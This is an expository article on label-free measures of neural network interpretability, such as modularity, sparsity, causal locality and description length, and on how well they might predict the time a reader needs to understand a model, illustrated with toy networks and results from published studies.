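# Measuring how easy a trained model is to understand without human concept labels

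## What is being measured, and what would count as success

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Some networks appear easier to analyze and explain than others, and researchers have proposed many scores for this difference. Some scores compare the parts of a network with a list of concept labels, which are human-supplied names for things in the data, such as "dog" or "stripes". Label-free measures instead use quantities such as the number of connections or the number of bits an explanation takes up. Such a measure would be useful if it predicted how long a person needs to work out what a network does. Whether any of them does so has to be tested, and the test requires a careful definition of what the measure should predict.

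### The parts of a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output. Its *weights* are the constants in that calculation. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets them by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are mostly right.

A *neuron* is one small step in the model's calculation. It multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its *activation*. The weights are fixed after training, but activations change with every input, so researchers can see which inputs make a neuron respond. A *unit* is any part of the model that researchers examine on its own, whether a neuron, a channel or a learned feature.

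A *circuit* is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a small one in a language model trained on Python code. The model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) copies this information to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes (individual neurons and channels) and 9 edges (the nonzero weights between them).

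*Ablation* means switching off part of a model, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what changes. Gao and colleagues found that their models still did the tasks with everything outside the circuits frozen at its average, but performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuits. Few circuits account for a model's behaviour so fully. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

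A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes studying neurons one by one confusing. One suspected cause is *superposition*, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, because neurons with mixed responses can also arise in other ways.

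A single neuron in a model often stands for several things. A common remedy is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary and then rebuild the original activations from those features. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one thing.

### Scoring a network with concept labels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known label-based score in *Network Dissection*. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, in which people had marked where objects, parts, materials, textures and colours appear, mostly pixel by pixel. They then tested every unit of an image network as a possible detector of each of 1,197 concepts. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was above the level it exceeds at only 0.5% of locations. They divided the area where these regions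 overlapped the human outlines of a concept by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio was above 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts for which it had a detector. The 0.04 threshold is lenient, and other thresholds changed the counts, but the ordering of the networks stayed stable.

Network Dissection replaced each of the 256 units in one layer with a random blend of all of them (mathematically, a rotation). The next layer could undo the blending exactly, so the network's outputs stayed the same, but the number of distinct concept detectors fell by 80%. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and differ greatly in how readable their units are, so interpretability has to be measured separately from accuracy.

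Concept labels have two drawbacks as the basis of that measure. They take a great deal of human work, as did each of the five earlier collections that Broden merges. They also leave out any concept that nobody put on the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit matching a perfectly understandable concept scores badly if Broden lacks that concept, and their own check with human raters supports this. In the highest layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the lowest layer the figures were 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attributed to Broden's limited range of colours and textures.

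A deeper objection to human concept labels is that a model may not use human concepts at all. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used a Fourier transform, in effect treating numbers as waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. A search for the steps of ordinary addition would have found nothing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give an example from chess. Researchers extracted concepts new to human players from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. A list of concepts drawn up beforehand would not have included them. Hewitt and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, because a researcher who labels a neuron "sentiment" will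 tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.

One reply is that ordinary language is enough, since a long description can stand in for a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues largely grant this, but object that the descriptions would be cumbersome. Their concession is useful for measurement, because it means that a concept that takes a paragraph to state can still be understood, and we can measure how much longer it takes to grasp.

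Labels have an advantage over counts of connections because they tie a unit to something in the world. A nine-edge circuit would look excellent by its size even if nobody could say what any of its nodes responded to. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and for this reason they also interpreted some of their circuits by hand.

### The model, the explanation and the reader

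People use the word "interpretable" for three different things, which causes much confusion. The first is a property of the model that a program can compute from the weights alone, such as the share of weights that equal zero. The second is a property of an explanation of the model, such as its length or its faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the full model computes. The third is how well a reader, either a person or an AI agent, performs when trying to understand the model.

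Circuit size measures the smallest circuit that a particular search method found at a particular standard of performance, so it is easily mistaken for a property of the network alone. Gao and colleagues' automatic search left in a few nodes that hardly mattered, which they removed by hand from the circuits they studied closely. A better search would have found smaller circuits in the same models, making them look simpler.

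Scores for sparse autoencoders have a similar flaw. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* criticises the usual procedure, in which a language model writes a one-sentence explanation of a feature and the score depends on how well a language model can use that sentence to predict when the feature is active. A low score may mean that the feature is obscure or just that the explanation is poor.

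How well people understand a model can depend on how it is presented. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the formula used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. People who saw the two-feature formula with its coefficients were best at anticipating its output. Yet in the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients were worse at correcting the formula when it made a large mistake, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. The researchers conclude that interpretability is a latent property, which they can influence and whose effects they can observe, but which they cannot measure directly. Their result also means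 that what counts as "easier to understand" depends on the task.

Some definitions of interpretability ignore how much effort understanding takes. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) define interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms that a human understands. They accept that the Linux source code therefore counts as interpretable, even if it overwhelms a developer who opens it. This definition is coherent, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether understanding a model will take an afternoon or a decade.

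### Study time

A label-free measure should predict *study time*, the time a given reader with given tools needs to reach an understanding that passes a stated test.

The usual test of understanding is prediction. In what Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call forward simulation, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, the reader receives an explanation and an input and has to state what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In their counterfactual version, the reader says what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Prediction fits Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. The test needs a baseline because people can often guess what a competent model will do without looking inside, so Barez and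 colleagues subtract the accuracy of readers who have no explanation from that of readers who have one.

Unusual inputs are a harder and better test of understanding. In one of the models that Gao and colleagues examined, a circuit decides whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Someone who understands this can predict that a very long list will dilute the average and lead the model to close a nested list with too few brackets, which its behavior on short lists would hardly suggest. The prediction was correct, and very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

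We need to specify the reader because readers differ in more than speed. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares people and AI agents at reverse engineering compiled programs, which means working out what procedure a program carries out by examining the program itself. An earlier human study using the same seven-point scale of understanding found that self-described experts gained understanding faster than novices. In the 2026 comparison, the best humans averaged 6.70 points on one program and 5.50 on another, while the strongest group of agents averaged 5.20 and 5.07. The second program was clearly harder than the first for the people but only slightly harder for the agents. If that pattern is common, there may be no single ranking of systems by difficulty for a measure to recover, and a measure that works for human readers will need to be tested again for agents.

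Some readers never pass. The data should include them as unfinished, along with the hours they spent. Dropping them leaves only the quick readers of the hardest models, which makes those models look easier than they are.

### The test of a measure

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that computed proxies such as sparsity are most appropriate once tests with human readers have shown that they track how well people understand a model. A good proxy for study time must rank models of equal performance in the order of their study times. Performance must be equal because a network that does less is usually easier to explain, and one that always gives the same answer is trivial to explain. The proxy must also add information beyond model size, which is easy to count and may by itself account for much of the difference in study time, as program length has in studies of software.

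To illustrate the ranking with invented numbers, suppose five models perform equally well on a task, their circuits have 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 edges, and equally skilled readers take the following times to pass the same test.

| Edges | Hours (invented) | Rank by edges | Rank by hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 6 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 80 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
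| 160 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orderings. It equals 1 when they agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. With *n* models and rank differences *d*, and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The squared differences here add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Five models is a small sample. Of the 120 possible orderings of five study times, 8 would give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high about 7% of the time. Model size could also explain the result. Suppose the five models in this invented example have 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 million weights. Size alone would then rank the study times perfectly, and counting edges would add nothing. The ranking would also be unclear if the reader of the 40-edge circuit had given up after four hours, because that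 circuit might have needed more or less time than the 80-edge circuit, which took five.

### Where human judgement comes back in

The test should check whether the measure predicts how easily human readers understand a model. If the measure itself also relies on human judgement, a good correlation may show only that one human judgement resembles another.

Human judgement often enters through the choice of tasks. Gao and colleagues average their circuit sizes over 20 simple, handmade Python tasks, and they chose which circuits to study closely partly because those circuits looked simple. Counting the edges required no concept labels, but somebody first had to recognise "closing a string" as a single behaviour worth isolating, which amounts to a concept label for the task. Nobody knows how the same measure would behave on whatever tasks a network's computation divides into.

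Human concepts can also enter the measurement through language models used as judges, because these models learned from human writing. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses them to test how interpretable a model is, but says it is unclear how well the results carry over to people. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two language models described what sets of images had in common. The researchers then used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how similar the descriptions were, so the measured agreement partly reflects what CLIP learned from human captions.

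*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses CLIP as a "human proxy" and counts agreement with Broden's labels as an implicit human evaluation.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, started from an experiment in which a person sees images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images fits the strong set. They replaced the person with an image-similarity model and used its average probability of choosing correctly as the unit's score. The score correlates well with human results and is far easier to obtain. However, it is best understood as a simulated reader, and its success is not evidence that sparse or modular networks are quicker to understand. Simulated readers can also be unreliable in parts of a network. *Identifying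 Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) tried a similar substitution with LPIPS, a similarity metric fitted to human judgements. It matched people in the early layers of one network, so the researchers kept most of their later analysis to an early layer.

The answer key is the least visible way for human concepts to enter the measurement. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tests whether AI agents that explain circuits reproduce the explanations human researchers gave in six earlier studies. The scoring needs no human supervision, but an agent could lose marks for a correct explanation in unfamiliar terms.

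## Modularity, sparsity and causal locality

Modularity, sparsity and causal locality can be calculated from a network and a chosen behaviour, without concept labels. Modularity is how far a network divides into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. Sparsity is how few weights, activations or parts are in use. Causal locality is how few parts someone must change to alter a behaviour, and how little else changes. Working through a small network by hand shows how the formulas for these measures behave.

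### One function, two networks

The example network has two inputs (x1 and x2), four hidden units and two outputs (y1 and y2). It is linear, so each hidden unit is a weighted sum of the inputs and each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units.

In Version A, x1 feeds the four hidden units with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and x2 feeds them with weights (0, 0, 1, 1). The output y1 is the sum of the hidden units weighted by the first list, and y2 is the sum weighted by the second. Units 1 and 2 both equal x1, so y1 = 2x1. Likewise, y2 = 2x2.

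Version B replaces the two lists with (1, 1, 1, 1)/√2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/√2. Units 1 and 2 each hold (x1 + x2)/√2, and units 3 and 4 each hold (x1 − x2)/√2. Adding all four and dividing by √2 gives y1 = 2x1, because the x2 terms cancel. Subtracting the last two units from the first two and dividing by √2 gives y2 = 2x2. No test that compares only inputs and outputs could distinguish the two versions.

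### Modularity

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each connection is an edge. The size of the connection's weight, ignoring its sign, is the weight of the edge. For a division of the neurons into clusters X₁ to Xₖ, the normalised cut is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the edge weights at each neuron in the cluster, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice, once for each end. A low cut means that the network is modular.

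Version A splits into one group containing x1, units 1 and 2, and y1, and another containing everything else. No edge connects the two groups, so the cut is 0. In Version B, every hidden unit connects to every input and output. The same grouping leaves 4 edges inside each group and 8 between them, so each group contributes 8/(8 + 2×4) = 1/2 and the cut is 1. No other division of Version B into two groups has a lower cut.

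The cut divided by the number of clusters is the probability that a randomly chosen edge leads out of its cluster. To choose the edge, we pick a cluster at random and then pick one of the edge ends in it, with heavier edges more likely. The probability is 0 in Version A and 1/2 in Version B.

Finding the best division of a large network is computationally infeasible, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering:

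1. Put the edge weights in a matrix M and each neuron's total edge weight on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Compute the k eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹M with the smallest eigenvalues. These give every neuron k coordinates, which tend to be similar for strongly connected neurons.
3. Sort the neurons into k clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points.

A low cut may only reflect a layer's mix of large and small weights. To check this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and compared the trained network with its shuffled copies. Shuffling Version A's weights can produce 4,900 different arrangements. Ignoring any unit left without connections, 298 of them (6%) also split perfectly, so even a cut of 0 is modest evidence in a network this small. Shuffling Version B doesn't change its cut, because all its weights are the same size.

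Larger trained networks are consistently more modular than their shuffled versions, but only slightly. Filan and colleagues trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits and pruned away 90% of the connections. With ten clusters, the average cut was 7.14 for the trained networks and 7.40 for their shuffles. All ten networks had a lower cut than every one of their 320 shuffles. These cuts mean that about 71% of the edge weight in a cluster led out of it, against 74% after shuffling. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered the figure to 67%, which is still too high to study one cluster and safely ignore the others.

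Larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were also more clusterable than nearly all of their shuffled versions. A mid-sized network usually was not, unless the researchers used both dropout and pruning. Some of the digit networks had a cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons had become disconnected from the rest. In those networks the score did not measure how clusterable most of the neurons were, so Filan and colleagues retrained them.

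Modules can be defined by what units do as well as by how they are connected. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) group units by functional similarity, which they measure either "upstream", by how units respond to inputs, or "downstream", by how units affect outputs. Their score, Q, is the share of all similarity that falls within clusters, minus the share expected by chance.

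By this standard the two example networks are equally modular. In both, unit 1 behaves exactly like unit 2, and unit 3 exactly like unit 4. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the similarity between the pairs is zero, and Q = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in both versions. Version B has two modules, one for the sum of the inputs and one for their difference, but the normalised cut does not detect them because both connect to every input and output.

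Lange and colleagues found that, in trained networks, the upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which units belong together, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little. Understanding what a module detects may therefore require a different grouping of units from understanding what it does. There is some encouraging evidence for weight-based clusters. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Casper, Hod and colleagues, reports that image classifiers are often both highly clusterable and locally specialised, meaning that their clusters perform distinct subtasks.

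### Sparsity

The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero weights, called the L0 norm. It is 8 for Version A and 16 for Version B. But it counts a weight of 0.0001 as much as a weight of 1, and ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros.

*Kurtosis* avoids this problem by measuring how far a set of numbers is concentrated near its average with occasional extreme values. For activations *a* with average ā, it is

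kurtosis = average of (*a* − ā)⁴ / (average of (*a* − ā)²)².

A normal, bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a unit that is usually inactive and occasionally very active has a higher kurtosis. Suppose the two inputs in the example are independent and each is 0 90% of the time, and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal chance. The hidden units then have a kurtosis of 10 in Version A and 6.5 in Version B, because mixing independent signals produces a distribution closer to normal. If the inputs were themselves normally distributed, the hidden units would have a kurtosis of 3 in both versions, so the measure could not distinguish them.

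Computing kurtosis on the example's weights instead of its activations reverses the ranking, giving 1 for Version A and 2.33 for Version B. Half of Version A's weights are zeros and half are ones, and an even split between two values has the lowest possible kurtosis.

Circuit size applies the idea of sparsity to a single behaviour. To reproduce y1 exactly, Version A needs 2 hidden units and 4 edges, and Version B needs 4 hidden units and 8 edges. In a real model an exact match is usually out of reach, so researchers set a standard of faithfulness. A common version of it is

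faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing)).

Here *m* is a score on the task, "circuit" means the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and "nothing" means the model with every part ablated. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone 3.6 and the fully ablated model 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. A related measure, completeness, uses the same formula but replaces the circuit's score with the score of the model when only the circuit is ablated. It should be close to 0, since little of the behaviour should survive without the circuit.

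### Causal locality

Causal locality needs two numbers. One is the share of an ablation's total effect that falls on the target behaviour:

share = |change in target| / Σ |change in each behaviour|.

The other is the number of parts needed to reproduce the behaviour, which is the circuit size measured in units.

Removing unit 1 from Version A changes y1 from 2x1 to x1 and does not change y2, so the whole effect falls on y1. In Version B, the same removal subtracts (x1 + x2)/2 from both outputs, so each output's share of the effect is 1/2.

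| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised cut, two clusters | 0 | 1 |
| Functional modularity, Q | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nonzero weights | 8 | 16 |
| Hidden units needed for y1 | 2 | 4 |
| Edges needed for y1 | 4 | 8 |
| Share of unit 1's effect that falls on y1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The share is easy to compute here because the network has only two outputs. A language model has no complete list of behaviours, so the sum in the formula covers only the tasks someone tested. An ablation can therefore look local even if it damages behaviours that nobody tested.

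### Dependence on the basis

Version B is Version A with its hidden layer rotated. The *basis* of a layer is the set of directions that serve as its axes, one for each unit. Suppose a rotation R acts on the hidden activations, and the next set of weights includes the reverse rotation R⁻¹. The two cancel:

(W_out R⁻¹)(R W_in) = W_out W_in.

Bau and colleagues used such a rotation to destroy most of a layer's concept detectors. The label-free measures are just as sensitive to rotation, because the cut, the count of weights, the circuit size and the causal share all depend on the basis in which the network is written.

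A poor score may therefore mean only that the network was measured in the wrong basis. A reader who notices that Version B works with sums and differences can explain it almost as briefly as Version A, so some description-length measures let an explanation change the basis first. Researchers can also train a network so that its units score well without a change of basis.

With a nonlinearity between the layers, rotating the hidden layer can change the function the network computes. Most networks apply a function to each hidden unit separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If both versions use ReLU and the inputs are x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, version A's hidden units become (1, 1, 0, 0) and its outputs (2, 0). Version B's hidden units become (0, 0, √2, √2) and its outputs (2, −2), so the two versions no longer compute the same function.

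The remedy is only partial. Reordering the units still leaves the outputs unchanged, as does doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it. This rescaling changes the edge weights, and therefore the cut. Many parts of a language model also have no such nonlinearity, so they can still be rotated freely. Where there is one, it encourages features to line up with units, but superposition may still spread them across several.

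In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues tested whether neurons make a poor basis for language models, as researchers had largely assumed when they turned to sparse autoencoders. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, and the task of making verbs agree with their subjects, for example by preferring "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They scored every neuron or feature for its contribution, kept the highest scorers, set the rest to their averages, and computed faithfulness and completeness.

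Earlier work took a layer's neurons to be its outputs, which come after a final matrix has mixed the values inside the layer. Arora and colleagues used the values just before that mixing, where a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and found circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced the usual method of scoring contributions with a more accurate one. With both changes, they needed only about 200 neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly the same as the number of features needed with a sparse autoencoder. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

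The hundredfold gap is what we would expect from basis dependence, since the mixed outputs have no favoured axes. But a circuit of 200 neurons may be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues also counted connections, they needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. In another example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and from these they chose by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and strengthening or weakening five of the six changed the model's answer in the expected way. They concede that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

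### Does locating a fact show where to change it?

Early tests showed that finding where a network stores a fact, using a measure of causal locality, does not reliably identify a good place to change that fact.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*. The researcher gives a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saves all its internal activations. In a second run, random noise corrupts the words "Space Needle", and the model can no longer answer. In a third run, with the same noise, the researcher restores the saved activations at one word and a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

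effect = *p*(Seattle | noise, restored part) − *p*(Seattle | noise).

On average, the largest effects came from the early and middle layers, at the last word of the subject. The important parts of those layers were the MLPs, the blocks that contain the neurons. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, overwrites a fact by changing MLP weights in one of those layers, and it worked well.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, looked at individual facts instead of averages. They traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. Many facts seemed to lie outside the layers that editing methods usually change, yet editing at those layers still worked. At the default layer of the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of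 the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also looked at three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of the remaining variation. Tracing helped most when the editing task closely copied the tracing procedure, including its noise.

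Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing still reveals where a model carries information during a calculation, but not where an intervention works best. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so an edit at one layer may override what another contributes.

Later work supports coarse localisation. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to the same general region that Meng and colleagues had found, but the best layers to edit were not exactly the ones identified by tracing, so Park and Jo chose them by testing edits directly. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) shows that a precise location can change with the wording of the prompt, as tracing put the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris at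 layer 16, 12 or 20 for different wordings.

Another reply is that tracing identifies the wrong thing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the stage where a model looks up a fact from the later stage where it extracts the answer. It proposes that robust edits should target the lookup, because editing the extraction leaves the knowledge in place and another route may recover it. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that nobody knows where an ordinary model really stores a fact, so comparing localisation methods shows only whether they agree. It therefore fixes which parameters will store certain facts before the model learns them, so that methods can be tested against a known location.

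These results show that a plausible locality score can be almost useless for a task it seemed directly suited to. That task was editing a fact, which is not the same as understanding a model, so causal locality may still predict study time.

### Compensation after ablation

Causal locality also assumes that ablating a part shows what that part was doing. This assumption often fails in language models because other parts partly compensate for the ablated one.

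*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts, and compared each layer's direct and total effects on the answer's logit (the raw score that the model later converts into a probability). The *direct effect* is what the layer adds to the logit with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how much the logit changes when later layers also respond to the ablation. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation might also damage whatever depends on the missing layer. After an ablation in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

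Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

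A language model rescales its running total to a standard size before producing its answer, and this step causes part of the repair without any response from other heads or neurons. Suppose the outputs of Version A were rescaled this way and x2 were 0. Removing unit 1 would halve y1, but the rescaling would restore it completely, so the ablation would seem to have no effect. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this step and doubt that the rest has one simple explanation.

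*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that nothing switches on after an ablation, and that some units always counteract others, so removing the stronger side also removes the opposition. For example, if a head adds 1.0 to an answer and a later neuron always subtracts 30% of whatever the head adds, the total is 0.7. Removing the head brings the total to 0, a drop of 0.7 instead of 1.0, so the model appears to have repaired 0.3.

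To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually weakened the signal in these neurons and measured how the units downstream responded. A unit that activates only when the main neurons fail should respond suddenly past some threshold, whereas a unit that constantly opposes them should respond in proportion. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had responses that fitted a straight line with a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. The researchers could also estimate the strength of the coupling from the weights alone, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

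This is good evidence for standing counterweights on one task, although the researchers had selected units whose weights already linked them to words for truth and falsity. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the sources of repair in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads ablated, the repair was 0.97 logits, and just over half of it came from components other than the heads known to suppress the answer, so a full account of repair has to include those components too.

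Compensation by other parts of the model can distort the causal share in either direction. Suppose that, without compensation, an ablation would lower the target behaviour by 1.0 and an unrelated one by 0.3, giving a share of 0.77. If other parts make up for 70% of the drop in the target behaviour and none of the drop in the unrelated one, both measured effects are 0.3 and the share falls to 0.5. If they restore only the unrelated behaviour, the ablation looks more local than it should.

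### Several circuits for one behaviour

Measuring circuit size assumes that a behaviour has a smallest circuit worth finding, but several circuits may tie for smallest. For example, if a circuit in Version A only had to get the sign of y1 right, unit 1 alone would be enough, and so would unit 2.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the extent of this problem in networks small enough to search very thoroughly. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 different circuits that perfectly reproduced the network's behavior. On average, each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways.

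The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, presumably because the extra tasks used neurons that would otherwise have been spare. In the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the search found 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

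Their networks are tiny, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a text. The researchers automatically extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but the edges found with only one kind of word also helped with the other. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In a control experiment on small networks that did use two mechanisms, the same tests detected the difference.

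Whether many valid circuits are a problem depends on what the reader wants. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who needs only good predictions may accept any explanation that provides them. Such a reader could pass the study-time test with any one of the 85 XOR circuits. A reader who wants to know which mechanism the network uses might never finish studying it.

A score based on circuit size has a more immediate problem, because the size depends on the inputs used to find the circuit. Makou and colleagues consistently extracted larger circuits with rare words, but found no reliable sign that these circuits computed anything different. Repeated searches with the same kind of word also gave different circuits. Keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen parts during testing, instead of only the chosen edges, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two models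 can be compared fairly only if the inputs, the search method and the test are the same for both. Makou and colleagues also suggest repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select.

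## Description length

Circuit size counts every edge separately, even when a hundred edges repeat one pattern that a reader could learn once. Description length, a more general measure, is the number of bits needed to state an explanation and whatever the explanation leaves out. One bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question, so naming one item out of 1,024 takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

### The minimum description length principle

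Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation of some data is the one with the lowest total

L(data) = L(explanation) + L(data | explanation).

L(explanation) is the length of the explanation in bits. L(data | explanation) is the number of further bits someone would need to reconstruct the data exactly.

Suppose a model answers yes or no to each of 1,024 possible inputs. Without an explanation, we would have to list all the answers, using one bit for each. If a rule fails on a few inputs, we can correct it by naming those inputs, using 10 bits for each.

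| Explanation (invented figures) | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Rough rule, wrong on 8 inputs | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Exact rule | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The rough rule has the lowest total. The exact rule removes 80 bits of corrections but takes 150 more bits to state.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to trained networks in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. The data are what the model computes, the first term is the complexity of the explanation, and the second term measures how unfaithful it is. Researchers can inspect the whole model rather than infer it from noisy observations, so Gauderis and colleagues suggest fixing a standard of faithfulness and then looking for the shortest explanation that meets it. In the example, someone who accepts errors on 1% of inputs would choose the rough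 rule, and someone who accepts none would choose the exact one.

### The choice of language

The number of bits depends on the code used for the description, so whoever designs the code decides which structures have short descriptions. An efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an item to which it assigns probability *p*, so an item with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

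Versions A and B of the small network from the discussion of modularity have the same description length under one code and very different lengths under another. Each has 16 possible connections, whose weights take only two values (0 and 1 in Version A, 1/√2 and −1/√2 in Version B). A code that spends one bit on each weight describes either network in 16 bits, plus a few bits to state the two possible values. Another code lists only the nonzero weights, using 4 bits to name each position and, in Version B, 1 bit for the sign. Under this code, Version A has 8 weights to list and takes 8 × 4 = 32 bits, while Version B has 16 and takes 16 × 5 = 80 bits.

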